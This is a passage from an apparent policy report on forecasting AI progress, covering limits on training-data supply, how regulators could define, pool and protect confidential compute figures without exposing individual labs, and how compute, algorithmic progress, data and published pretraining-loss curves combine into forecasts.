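Images could add the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, before filtering. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that this would be enough to prevent a shortage. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly another 1,000 trillion tokens of text, and using both sources would delay full use of the available data by about a year and a half. The researchers thought developers were unlikely to use this text at scale, because of privacy law and because rival companies each hold part of it. Meta has nonetheless trained Llama 4 on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, so a few companies can use data that their competitors can't.

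### Text that developers can't or may not use

The 300 trillion figure is adjusted for quality and repetition, but not for whether developers have permission to use the text. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect their pages, block crawlers by technical means, or put pages behind a login. EU law lets copyright owners opt their work out of commercial text mining. In the United States, courts are still deciding when a company may train on copyrighted text without a license.

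These restrictions would have to be very broad to change the date much. If developers lost half the stock, they would run out only nine months sooner at 2.5-fold growth, or a year and a half sooner at 1.6-fold. This calculation treats all text as equally useful, though. News publishers, scientific journals and specialist forums have good reasons to restrict access, and their text is probably more useful per token than text from an average web page.

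Blocking crawlers mainly limits future collection, because companies may keep pages they have already copied. Educating Silicon notes that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers and that Google surely has a much fuller copy of the web than Common Crawl. New restrictions could therefore hurt new developers more than established ones. A court ruling could also affect existing copies if it required companies to delete or stop using them.

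Licenses can replace some of the lost text and give developers access to archives that were never public. They also make access to data depend on price. In 2024 the leading labs spent far less on data than on compute, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Rich companies could then afford text that others couldn't, so the total amount in existence would be a poor guide to how much any particular developer could use.

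### What regulators could count instead

The number of tokens left has become a poor measure of whether data will limit AI progress, because better training methods can change the effective stock several-fold and a growing share of training uses text or tasks that the estimate leaves out. It is still a reasonable measure of a narrower risk, that developers who train mainly on new public text will run out of it.

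A company's total token count has similar problems. Suppose two companies each train on 40 trillion tokens. One uses 10 trillion tokens of human text four times, while the other uses 25 trillion once and adds 15 trillion synthetic tokens. The second has used two and a half times as much distinct human text, which the totals don't show.

The number of tokens in a text depends on how the developer divides it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's training text came to 12.5 trillion tokens, but would have come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other systems its developers compared. Regulators could avoid this inconsistency by also asking for the text's size in bytes.

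They could collect the following figures for each large training run.

| Figure | What it would tell a regulator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unique human text, in tokens and bytes | How much of the supply the developer has used | Near-duplicates and undetected AI text |
| Average number of epochs | How far the developer is stretching its text | Developers repeat some sources more than others |
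| Synthetic share, and which models wrote it | How much training depends on other models | Classifying rewritten web pages |
| Licensed share, and when licenses end | How exposed the developer is to prices and lawsuits | Confidential contracts |
| Number of checkable tasks, and attempts per task | Whether reinforcement learning is running short of new problems | Tasks vary greatly in difficulty |

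The figures would be most useful if they were tracked over time. If the amount of unique human text stopped growing while the number of training epochs and the share of synthetic data rose, a regulator would know that developers were working around a shortage. If benchmark scores kept improving at the same time, the workarounds would evidently be succeeding.

Some of this accounting is clearly practical. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, gives the model's pretraining data as exactly 804,755,808,835 tokens in 806 files and breaks the total down by training phase. Each file has a hash, a fingerprint that would let an auditor check that nobody had altered it. The dataset is less than a fiftieth the size of Inkling's, but larger developers also have to track their files to train on them.

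Few developers publish anything as precise. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in that model's training data documentation, and many of the entries for synthetic share in Tramel's tracker are blank. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts unique data points, which is the right place to start, but it relies on what outsiders can find. The EU's public summaries report the amount of text in ranges too wide to supply the missing figures.

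Regulators should also ask how much unique text is available in each language and field. Ni and colleagues note that collections of clinical records, robotics logs or text in less common languages often contain only around 500 million tokens. Developers can run out of Icelandic medical text, for example, long before they run out of English web pages.

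## How could confidential company figures be pooled without exposing any company?

AI companies could send their figures to a body they trust, which would check them, add them up and publish only totals that reveal little about any contributor. Chipmakers have done something similar for 40 years. Pooling figures is harder in frontier AI because there are so few large companies that one can sometimes subtract its own figure from a total and closely estimate a rival's. The companies would also have to agree on what to count.

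### Agreeing on what to count

A company can honestly report several different figures for the training compute of one model. The closest thing to a common standard is *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. It recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and accepting shortcuts that change the total by less than 5%. The count excludes recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

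The brief allows developers to calculate compute from either the model's design or the hardware, but its hardware method uses the chips' peak speed without adjusting for utilization. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the 3.8 × 10^25 calculated from the model's design. The difference matters little in a rough check of whether a model is near a legal threshold, which is the use the brief suggests, but a pooled total should not mix the two methods.

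Several other choices remain open or suit legal thresholds better than forecasts.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum's position | What a forecaster would want |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs | Leave out discarded versions and branches | A separate figure, because they use up chips |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed (a recital of the EU's AI Act counts it) | A separate figure |
| Post-training | Not addressed directly (the same recital counts it) | A separate figure |
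| Variants of one model | Report only the best one in each six-month period | The compute for all of them, with the shared base counted once |
| 8-bit and 16-bit operations | Count them equally | The format too, since a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations |

Suppose a lab uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 10^26 for post-training, 5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^26 on versions it abandons. It could report 4, 5, 5.5 or 7 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on which of these uses the definition counts. If every lab divided its compute this way and switched from the narrowest definition to the broadest in the same year, the reported industry total would rise by 75% even if no lab used more compute.

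The Frontier Model Forum would exclude compute used on discarded versions of a model because what developers learn from them doesn't go directly into the final model. This is reasonable for judging how capable the final model might be, but forecasting demand for chips requires counting the discarded versions too. If companies reported each item separately, they wouldn't have to agree on which ones to count, because regulators could add up whichever they needed.

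### Counting each chip once

Suppose a construction company builds a data center for 300,000 H100-equivalents, a cloud company runs it and an AI lab rents all of it. If all three report its capacity, the pooled total will be 900,000. The usual solution is to make one party responsible for reporting. For the EU's database on data center energy use, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator to report for each center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

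To count AI chips, a pooling body could ask both the labs that use them and the companies that own them, since the labs know how the chips were used and the owners know how many there are. Data center operators would often be the wrong companies to ask, because many run colocation centers, where customers install their own servers in rented space, and may not know what those servers do. The pooling body could give each site a code, add up only the labs' answers, and use the owners' answers to check them. It would know there was a mistake if, for example, a lab reported using 300,000 H100-equivalents at a site where the owner reported renting it 200,000.

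Chips also change hands partway through a reporting period. SpaceX and Anthropic could both have truthfully reported using Colossus 1 in the quarter when Anthropic took it over. Under the EU regulation, operators report a weighted average over the year for electrical capacity, but for servers they report what was in place on December 31. Either method would work for AI chips if every company used the same one, but capacity is growing so fast that a year-end figure will be well above the average for the year.

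### Collecting and checking the figures

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which has 50 member companies, gives chipmakers a reason to contribute their figures. According to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, a member that submits its revenue data on time receives a consolidated market report covering more than 150 products in four regions. AI labs might find a similar arrangement attractive, because none of them can calculate its share of the industry's compute from its own figures.

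The EU legally requires large data centers to report data, but the results have been poor. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) reports that only 770 data centers, about 35% of the estimated total, took part in the first round. The true compliance rate is unclear because nobody knows how many centers are large enough to be covered. Six countries supplied no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent ranges instead of exact figures for its three centers, so analysts couldn't add them to the other countries' data. A pooling body should therefore collect exact numbers even if it intends to publish only ranges.

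The analysts judged the figures from 76.8% of the participating centers to be reliable. Some of the other centers had apparently confused their units, and some reported figures implying more hours of full operation than the 8,760 in a year. For anyone interested in AI, the worst problem was that the measure of server capacity may not have captured the performance of servers built around GPUs, the chips most AI developers use.

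A checker could catch many errors in AI companies' reports with simple arithmetic. Suppose a lab reports a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s over 90 days. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^26 operations. The reported total would therefore require 65% utilization, far above the roughly 40% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. If the lab had used 8-bit arithmetic, utilization would be a plausible 33%, so the checker could ask which format the lab used.

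Forecasters also want companies' plans, which nobody can check in this way. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that companies report the expected dates, compute, data and location of a large training run before it starts. Belfield argues that this would add little work because they already have the information. Officials could check whether the planned training time, compute and amount of data were consistent with one another, and later compare the plan with what happened.

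Stronger checks are possible where companies or governments might lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chip counts by inspectors, logs of what each chip did, reruns of a sample of declared jobs, and whistleblower protection. Inspections could begin immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of development. The paper is about treaties that a government might try to break. A company has less to gain from misleading a statistical survey, unless the same figures also determine its legal duties.

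### Adding up figures that nobody else sees

WSTS never sees its members' individual revenue data. According to its *General Principles*, three outside firms with accountants' professional qualifications collect the figures, and one of them combines the regional totals into a world total. That firm then adds estimates for companies that don't take part. An AI pool would need such estimates too, because Chinese developers, for example, might not contribute to a Western scheme. The pool should publish what share of its total is estimated and what share comes from company records.

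Companies that don't trust any outside firm can use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a result without revealing the inputs. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, illustrates it with three people who want to know their average wage. Three AI companies with 1.7 million, 1.2 million and 600,000 H100-equivalents of compute could calculate their average in the same way.

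1. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it. Company A, for example, splits 17 into 40, −31 and 8.
2. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two.
3. Each company adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the sum.
4. Anyone can add the three sums to get the total.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Secret figure |
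|---|---|---|---|---|
| From company A | 40 | −31 | 8 | 17 |
| From company B | −25 | 52 | −15 | 12 |
| From company C | 14 | 9 | −17 | 6 |
| Announced sum | 29 | 30 | −24 | Total: 35 |

Company A sees −25 from B and 14 from C, but it can't work out either company's figure from these numbers. Real systems draw the pieces from a very large range, so a single piece reveals nothing about a company's figure.

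Employers in Boston have used this technology to measure pay gaps between men and women. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* describes a version in which employers hide their pay totals by adding huge random numbers. An early round covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that a later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce. Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for a state law on pay reporting.

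The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) reports that real payroll data had earlier shown a pay gap of 30 cents among participating employers, compared with 22 cents in US Department of Labor figures. By 2023 the employers' gap had fallen to 21 cents, according to Wojtanik's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). But employers volunteer for the survey, so the gap can change because different ones take part. Similarly, if a fast-growing lab dropped out of a voluntary pool of AI labs, growth across the pool would seem to slow.

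Secure computation makes errors harder to find. The EU's analysts could see that particular data centers had reported impossible values, but nobody in a fully encrypted system can look at one company's entry and ask about it. Programmers can build in automatic checks, such as a maximum value, though these will miss plausible but wrong figures. The method also doesn't stop the total from revealing information. In the example, company B can subtract its own 12 from the total of 35 and learn that A has at most 23.

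### When a total gives a company away

Statistical agencies risk exposing individual companies whenever they publish total sales for an industry with few companies. They usually assume that the greatest risk comes from a competitor. The second-largest company can estimate the largest company's sales most closely, because subtracting its own sales from the total gives it the lowest upper limit.

Many agencies use the p-percent rule to decide whether a total is safe. If X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, they withhold the total when

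X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

In other words, the smaller companies' combined contribution must be large enough to hide the largest company's figure to within p percent.

Suppose five labs have 55, 35, 4, 3 and 3 units of compute, for a total of 100. The second-largest lab can subtract its own 35 from the total to learn that the largest has at most 65, only 10 more than the true figure. If p is 20, the margin must be at least 20% of 55, or 11, so the agency must not publish the total. Other common rules give different answers for the same five labs.

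| Rule for publishing | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Five contribute | Publish |
| Largest has no more than 90% | 55% | Publish |
| Largest two have no more than 83.3% | 90% | Withhold |
| p-percent rule, with p = 20 | 10 is less than 11 | Withhold |

sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statisticians, recommends the p-percent rule. Limits on the largest company's share ignore what the second largest knows, and limits on the largest two can be too strict. With shares of 42, 42 and 16, for example, the largest two have 84%, so the limit in the table would block publication. Yet either of them could establish only that the other had at most 58, which is 38% too high.

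Agencies must keep the value of p secret. If a lab knows that the agency published a total using p = 20, it also knows that

x₁ ≤ (X − x₂) / 1.2

A lab with 35 units out of a published total of 100 could then lower its upper limit for the largest lab's figure from 65 units to about 54.

Readers can also uncover a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, an agency publishes a sector's total production, 56,600, and the figures for two of its three parts, 47,600 and 8,002. It withholds the third figure, but anyone can calculate that it is 998, so the agency has to withhold a second part as well. An AI pool would face a similar risk over time. If a sixth lab joined and the other five had barely grown, the increase in the total would be close to the new lab's figure.

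Real figures for AI capacity are less revealing than the invented ones. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the three leading labs behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 2.81 million H100-equivalents between them. The rule requires them to have only 0.35 million to hide OpenAI's 1.74 million at p = 20. Google also knows a lot about Anthropic's compute, because it rents chips to Anthropic. Even if Google knew the exact amount, the other two labs' combined 1.62 million would be enough to hide OpenAI's figure.

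Google could estimate OpenAI's figure more closely by combining an exact total with Epoch AI's ranges for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. If the errors in those ranges were independent, Google could place OpenAI between about 1.1 and 2.4 million. But Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is already narrower, so publishing the total would reveal little.

Training-run figures are harder to protect than capacity figures because one run can be much larger than the rest. If one lab's largest run took 10^27 FLOP and four others' took 5 × 10^25 each, the total would be 1.2 × 10^27. Any of the four could subtract its own run from the total and conclude that the largest took at most 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP, only 15% above the true figure. A pooling body could publish the five labs' total capacity but would have to withhold their total for training runs.

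### What protection costs

The body has alternatives to withholding an unsafe total, but each makes the total less useful. The table applies these alternatives to the labs with 55, 35, 4, 3 and 3 units.

| Remedy | What the second-largest lab could still learn | Cost to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a range of 80 to 120 | The largest has at most 85 | The total could grow by half without leaving the range |
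| Round to the nearest 10 | The largest has at most 70 | Small changes disappear |
| Add a random error of up to 20% | The largest has at most 90, if the published total happens to be 100 | Growth of 26% in a quarter could look like a fall of 16% or a rise of 89% |
| Publish only the growth rate | Nothing about the largest lab's level, unless it has an outside estimate of the total | Nobody can compare demand with the supply of chips |
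| Wait six months | The largest had at most 65 six months ago | If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the true total is now about 1.6 times as large |
| Give the total only to the regulator | Nothing | Outside experts can't check or use it |

Rounding is easy but gives weak protection, because the lab's best guess is still 65. Adding random errors protects more but is a poor choice for such a fast-moving series, because the errors can distort growth, which forecasters most want to know. The body would also have to publish the same altered figure every time, because otherwise readers could average several versions and remove most of the error.

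A sensible compromise would be to give the regulator the exact total immediately and publish a rounded figure six months later. The delay would matter less to forecasters than to stock traders, because leaving out the latest six months changes a multi-year growth rate very little. It would matter a lot, however, if the trend had changed sharply during those months.

The EU's data-center database shows that publishing totals and averages can still expose a company's figures. Each center's figures are confidential by law, and the public sees totals and averages for countries and for the EU. Averages by type or size of center appear only if at least three centers contribute, but the regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total energy or water use. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting center in the first round, so a national total would be that center's figure.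 The minimum of three also applies to centers rather than companies, so one company could own all three.

Others complain that the rules hide too much. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the Commission had adopted the confidentiality clause almost word for word from proposals by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. Ten legal scholars told them that the clause could violate transparency rules, including a treaty on access to environmental information. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the clause.

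Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Most centers didn't report even with the clause in place, so secrecy is not enough to get companies to cooperate. It may still help, since Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) attributes problems in the second round partly to worries about confidentiality. The Commission has since proposed a rating scheme that would publish some information on individual centers from 2027, according to The Brussels Times's *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

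Those running an AI pool could avoid part of this dispute by deciding before the first collection which figures would remain confidential and for how long. They would need to resist the request by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) that authorities erase data-center reports within two years, because erasure would prevent statisticians from correcting an old series when definitions changed.

### Who should hold the figures?

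| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics agency | Long experience of protecting business data | Little knowledge of AI |
| AI regulator | Can use the figures directly and may have the power to demand them | Companies may fear that it will use the figures against them |
| Industry body | Companies already trust it | Can't force anyone to report, and answers to the companies it measures |
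| Independent evaluator | Technical knowledge, and existing access to some labs | Depends on the labs' permission |
| Secure computation | Nobody sees another company's figures | Errors are hard to find and investigate |

A statistics agency with the legal power to collect the data would probably produce the best figures. It has no AI rules to enforce, so a company near a compute threshold would have less reason to distort its answers. The agency could borrow technical staff from the regulator to write the definitions and give the regulator the exact totals in return. The regulator would still need its own powers to investigate individual companies.

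The United States has no federal law that would compel AI companies to report, so an industry body is the more realistic option there. The chip industry has several examples, such as SEMI, a trade association that collects sales and order figures from suppliers of chipmaking equipment. A similar count of AI chip orders would give forecasters some warning of future capacity. The main danger is that a body run by the labs could choose flattering definitions or stop publishing when the numbers were unfavorable. An outside auditor could check the definitions, but only a contract or a law could make the body keep publishing.

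An evaluator such as METR could understand the data better than an accountant and spot errors that a simple formula would miss. However, Anthropic was able to redact much of METR's evidence on AI research, and if each lab could withhold its own figures, the pool would be missing the most interesting ones.

### What competitors may tell one another

Antitrust law limits how companies can share information, because rivals that know one another's plans can avoid competing. If each AI lab knew that the others intended to buy fewer chips next year, all of them could cut back without fear of falling behind, and customers might pay more for worse service. The risk is lower when companies share figures on past compute instead of plans, and when they share totals instead of individual figures.

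The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission once gave American companies clear criteria for a safe exchange of data, in their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996). Companies in other industries followed them too. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the results could not allow readers to identify any company's data.

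Both agencies withdrew the criteria in 2023. Exchanges that meet them are not automatically illegal, but companies no longer have official assurance that such exchanges are safe. The five leading AI labs would have failed the criteria even if they were still in force. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the five labs' combined compute and Google DeepMind about 26%, so both were over the limit, even though the combined total easily passes the p-percent rule. Adding a few more companies would bring both labs under the limit, but exchanging current plans would have failed the criteria regardless of how many companies contributed.

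Belfield argues that companies can avoid antitrust concerns by giving sensitive information to governments or the public instead of sharing it privately with selected competitors. Reporting to a government is much safer than private sharing, but public statements can still raise concerns because companies can use them to signal their intentions to rivals. The European Commission, for instance, objected to container shipping lines' public announcements of planned price increases.

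On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

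The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it much easier to pool compute figures. If officials said how old the data must be, how many companies must contribute and who may see the exact total, the labs would know what they could safely supply.

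WSTS produces forecasts without asking members for their own plans. Each company submits its view of how the whole market will develop over the next four years. WSTS combines these views statistically, and member representatives meet twice a year to agree on a final forecast. According to WSTS's *Information Management*, organizers tell competitors at its meetings that they may not exchange information on future pricing, inventories or the balance of supply and demand.

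AI labs could likewise forecast the industry's total compute and send their forecasts to an outside firm, so that they wouldn't have to meet. But a lab's view of the market is less informative than its own chip orders. With only five large labs, each lab's plans would also make up a big part of any honest forecast it gave, so the firm would have to protect each forecast as carefully as it would the plans.

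## How can compute, algorithms and data be combined into one forecast?

The usual way to combine the inputs is to multiply the growth of training compute by algorithmic progress. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a, then after t years effective compute has grown by

(g × a)^t

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases 125-fold over three years. Effective compute grows 1,000-fold over the same period if algorithmic progress is twofold a year, and 125,000-fold if it is tenfold. Researchers consider both rates plausible, so the forecast spans two orders of magnitude even if the fivefold figure is correct.

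Forecasters can also measure the combined effect of compute, algorithms and data directly, instead of multiplying the inputs. This became easier in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how well successive models predict text.

### How the errors add up

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(growth in effective compute) = t × (log g + log a)

If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of log g and log a, and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the total is

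σ = t × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year for past compute growth gives a σ₁ of about 0.05 in base-10 logarithms. Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, gives a σ₂ of about 0.55. If the two are uncorrelated, the 80% range for three years' growth runs from about 1,000-fold to 16 million-fold. Algorithmic progress then accounts for 99% of the variance, so better data on past compute would barely narrow the range.

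This calculation makes compute look more predictable than it is, because Epoch AI's interval describes growth from 2020 to 2025. The known record runs since mid-2025 imply growth of only 1.8-fold a year, or about sixfold over three years instead of 125-fold. The formula also assumes that each rate is constant but unknown, so any error repeats every year. If the errors were instead independent from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the combined error would grow only with the square root of t.

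Correlation matters most when both inputs are about equally uncertain. Suppose the best guess is that each input grows fourfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to eightfold. The central forecast is then 4,096-fold combined growth in three years, but the range around it depends on how correlated the two growth rates are.

| Correlation between the two rates | 80% range for three years' growth |
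|---|---|
| −0.5 | 510 to 33,000 |
| 0 | 220 to 78,000 |
| 0.5 | 110 to 150,000 |
| 1 | 64 to 262,000 |

Spending growth and algorithmic progress are probably positively correlated, because an investment boom pays for both chips and researchers, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. A slump would hurt both. Epoch AI left this correlation out of a 2023 model that estimated when AI might transform the economy. Each simulation multiplied spending, computing per dollar and algorithmic progress, then checked whether the result exceeded a required amount of effective compute. But the model drew the growth rates for spending and algorithms separately, so a simulated boom in spending didn't make fast algorithmic progress any more likely.

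The same model did cap algorithmic gains, unlike the simple formula. It replaced each uncapped gain v with l × (1 − e^(−v/l)), where l is the largest gain possible. If l is 1,000, an uncapped gain of 100-fold becomes 95-fold, and one of 1,000-fold becomes 632-fold.

Errors in measuring compute growth and algorithmic progress can offset each other. Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so if they overestimate growth in compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and the product of the two is roughly right. A forecaster who takes the two rates from different studies can't rely on the errors offsetting.

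Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the equation capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. With their central values, capability rises by about 0.57 a year on their scale if compute grows fivefold a year, and by 0.40 if it grows 1.8-fold. Their estimate of k was very uncertain. A lower k would make past algorithmic progress look faster, but each tenfold increase in effective compute would add less capability. These effects cancel as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate. A regulator who wants to forecast capability is therefore better off using the equation directly than calculating effective compute first.

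### Gains that multiplication counts twice

Some algorithmic gains exist only because compute grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.39. If compute grows fivefold a year, this advantage grows 1.9-fold a year, or 6.6-fold over three years.

Developers already use Transformers, and a scaling law fitted to Transformers already includes their better use of extra compute. The right input to that law is therefore a 125-fold increase. A forecaster who measured algorithmic progress against LSTMs would multiply 125 by 6.6 and get an 820-fold increase in effective compute, which would count the same gain twice if put into that law.

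Multiplication also gives the wrong forecast if compute growth changes. If compute grew 1.8-fold a year, the Transformer's advantage would only double over three years. A forecaster who still assumed a 6.6-fold increase in that advantage would overestimate effective compute by a factor of 3.3.

Growth in usable compute can also depend on algorithmic progress. Patel and Han argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. Bigger training runs tend to become numerically unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these problems. Such work may save little compute at a given scale, so it counts for little in studies of efficiency. Forecasters therefore can't safely hold algorithms fixed in the formula while letting compute grow fivefold a year, because developers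 might have no way to use the extra chips.

### Adding data

Effective compute has no separate place for data. The standard scaling law does:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- A and B determine how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little data.
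- α and β determine how quickly those two parts shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that E is 1.69, A is 406, B is 411, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. Suppose a developer starts with a trillion parameters and 45 trillion tokens, the size of the largest dataset disclosed by July 2026. Three years later, the developer has 125 times as much compute. The table compares using the extra compute for both a larger model and more data with using it only for a larger model.

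| | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 45 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.096 |
| Both grow | 11 | 503 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| Only the model grows | 125 | 45 | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.068 |

If a developer splits a 125-fold increase in compute evenly between model size and data, the avoidable loss roughly halves, but the dataset must grow from 45 trillion to 503 trillion tokens, well above the standard estimate of 300 trillion for all usable public text. If the dataset stays at 45 trillion tokens, the same compute reduces loss only as much as a ninefold increase split evenly. Even an infinitely large model would match only an 18-fold increase. A forecaster who multiplied compute by algorithmic progress would miss this effect of limited data.

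Better methods can also enter the formula, as multipliers on parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β

Here p and q are the gains in efficiency since the base year. If new methods doubled the value of each token every year, q would be 8 after three years. With the dataset still at 45 trillion tokens, the loss from limited data would fall to 0.035 and the total to 0.041, slightly lower than if the model and dataset had both grown but methods had not improved. When data is scarce, a method that gets more from each token helps much more than one that only makes larger models more efficient. A forecast that uses a single rate of algorithmic progress misses this difference.

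These numbers are illustrative, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to much smaller models, and small errors in the exponents matter a lot at this scale. Epoch AI's 2023 model gave β a standard deviation of 0.05. If B stays the same, raising β by that much cuts the starting loss due to limited data from 0.062 to 0.013, and lowering β by that much increases it to 0.30. But researchers estimate B and β together, so errors in one partly offset errors in the other.

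### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this measure to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. A model's loss reflects its compute, algorithms and data together, so forecasters can track it without knowing how much each contributed.

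*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text and averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. The result is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7. This means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is a perplexity of 2.1.

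Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table come from an article in a Chinese technology publication, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which may favor Claude slightly.

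| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own test) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

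*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with a loss of 0.732.

The bend makes a big difference to any forecast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If released models continue from GPT-6.2 Astra at the new rate, they will reach 0.70 in about April 2027, compared with August 2029 at the old rate.

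The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the curve bent because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity within months. If so, much of the fall was a one-off, and forecasters shouldn't extend the steep line. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test text is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens. That change could distort the early part of the curve, but it came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

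The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.023 a year from then to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, a speedup of a little over a quarter. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's curve might have concluded that pretraining had sped up sevenfold across the industry. Counting Anthropic's November internal model raises Anthropic's recent rate to about 0.031, but that compares an unreleased model with released ones.

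### Why the levels don't compare

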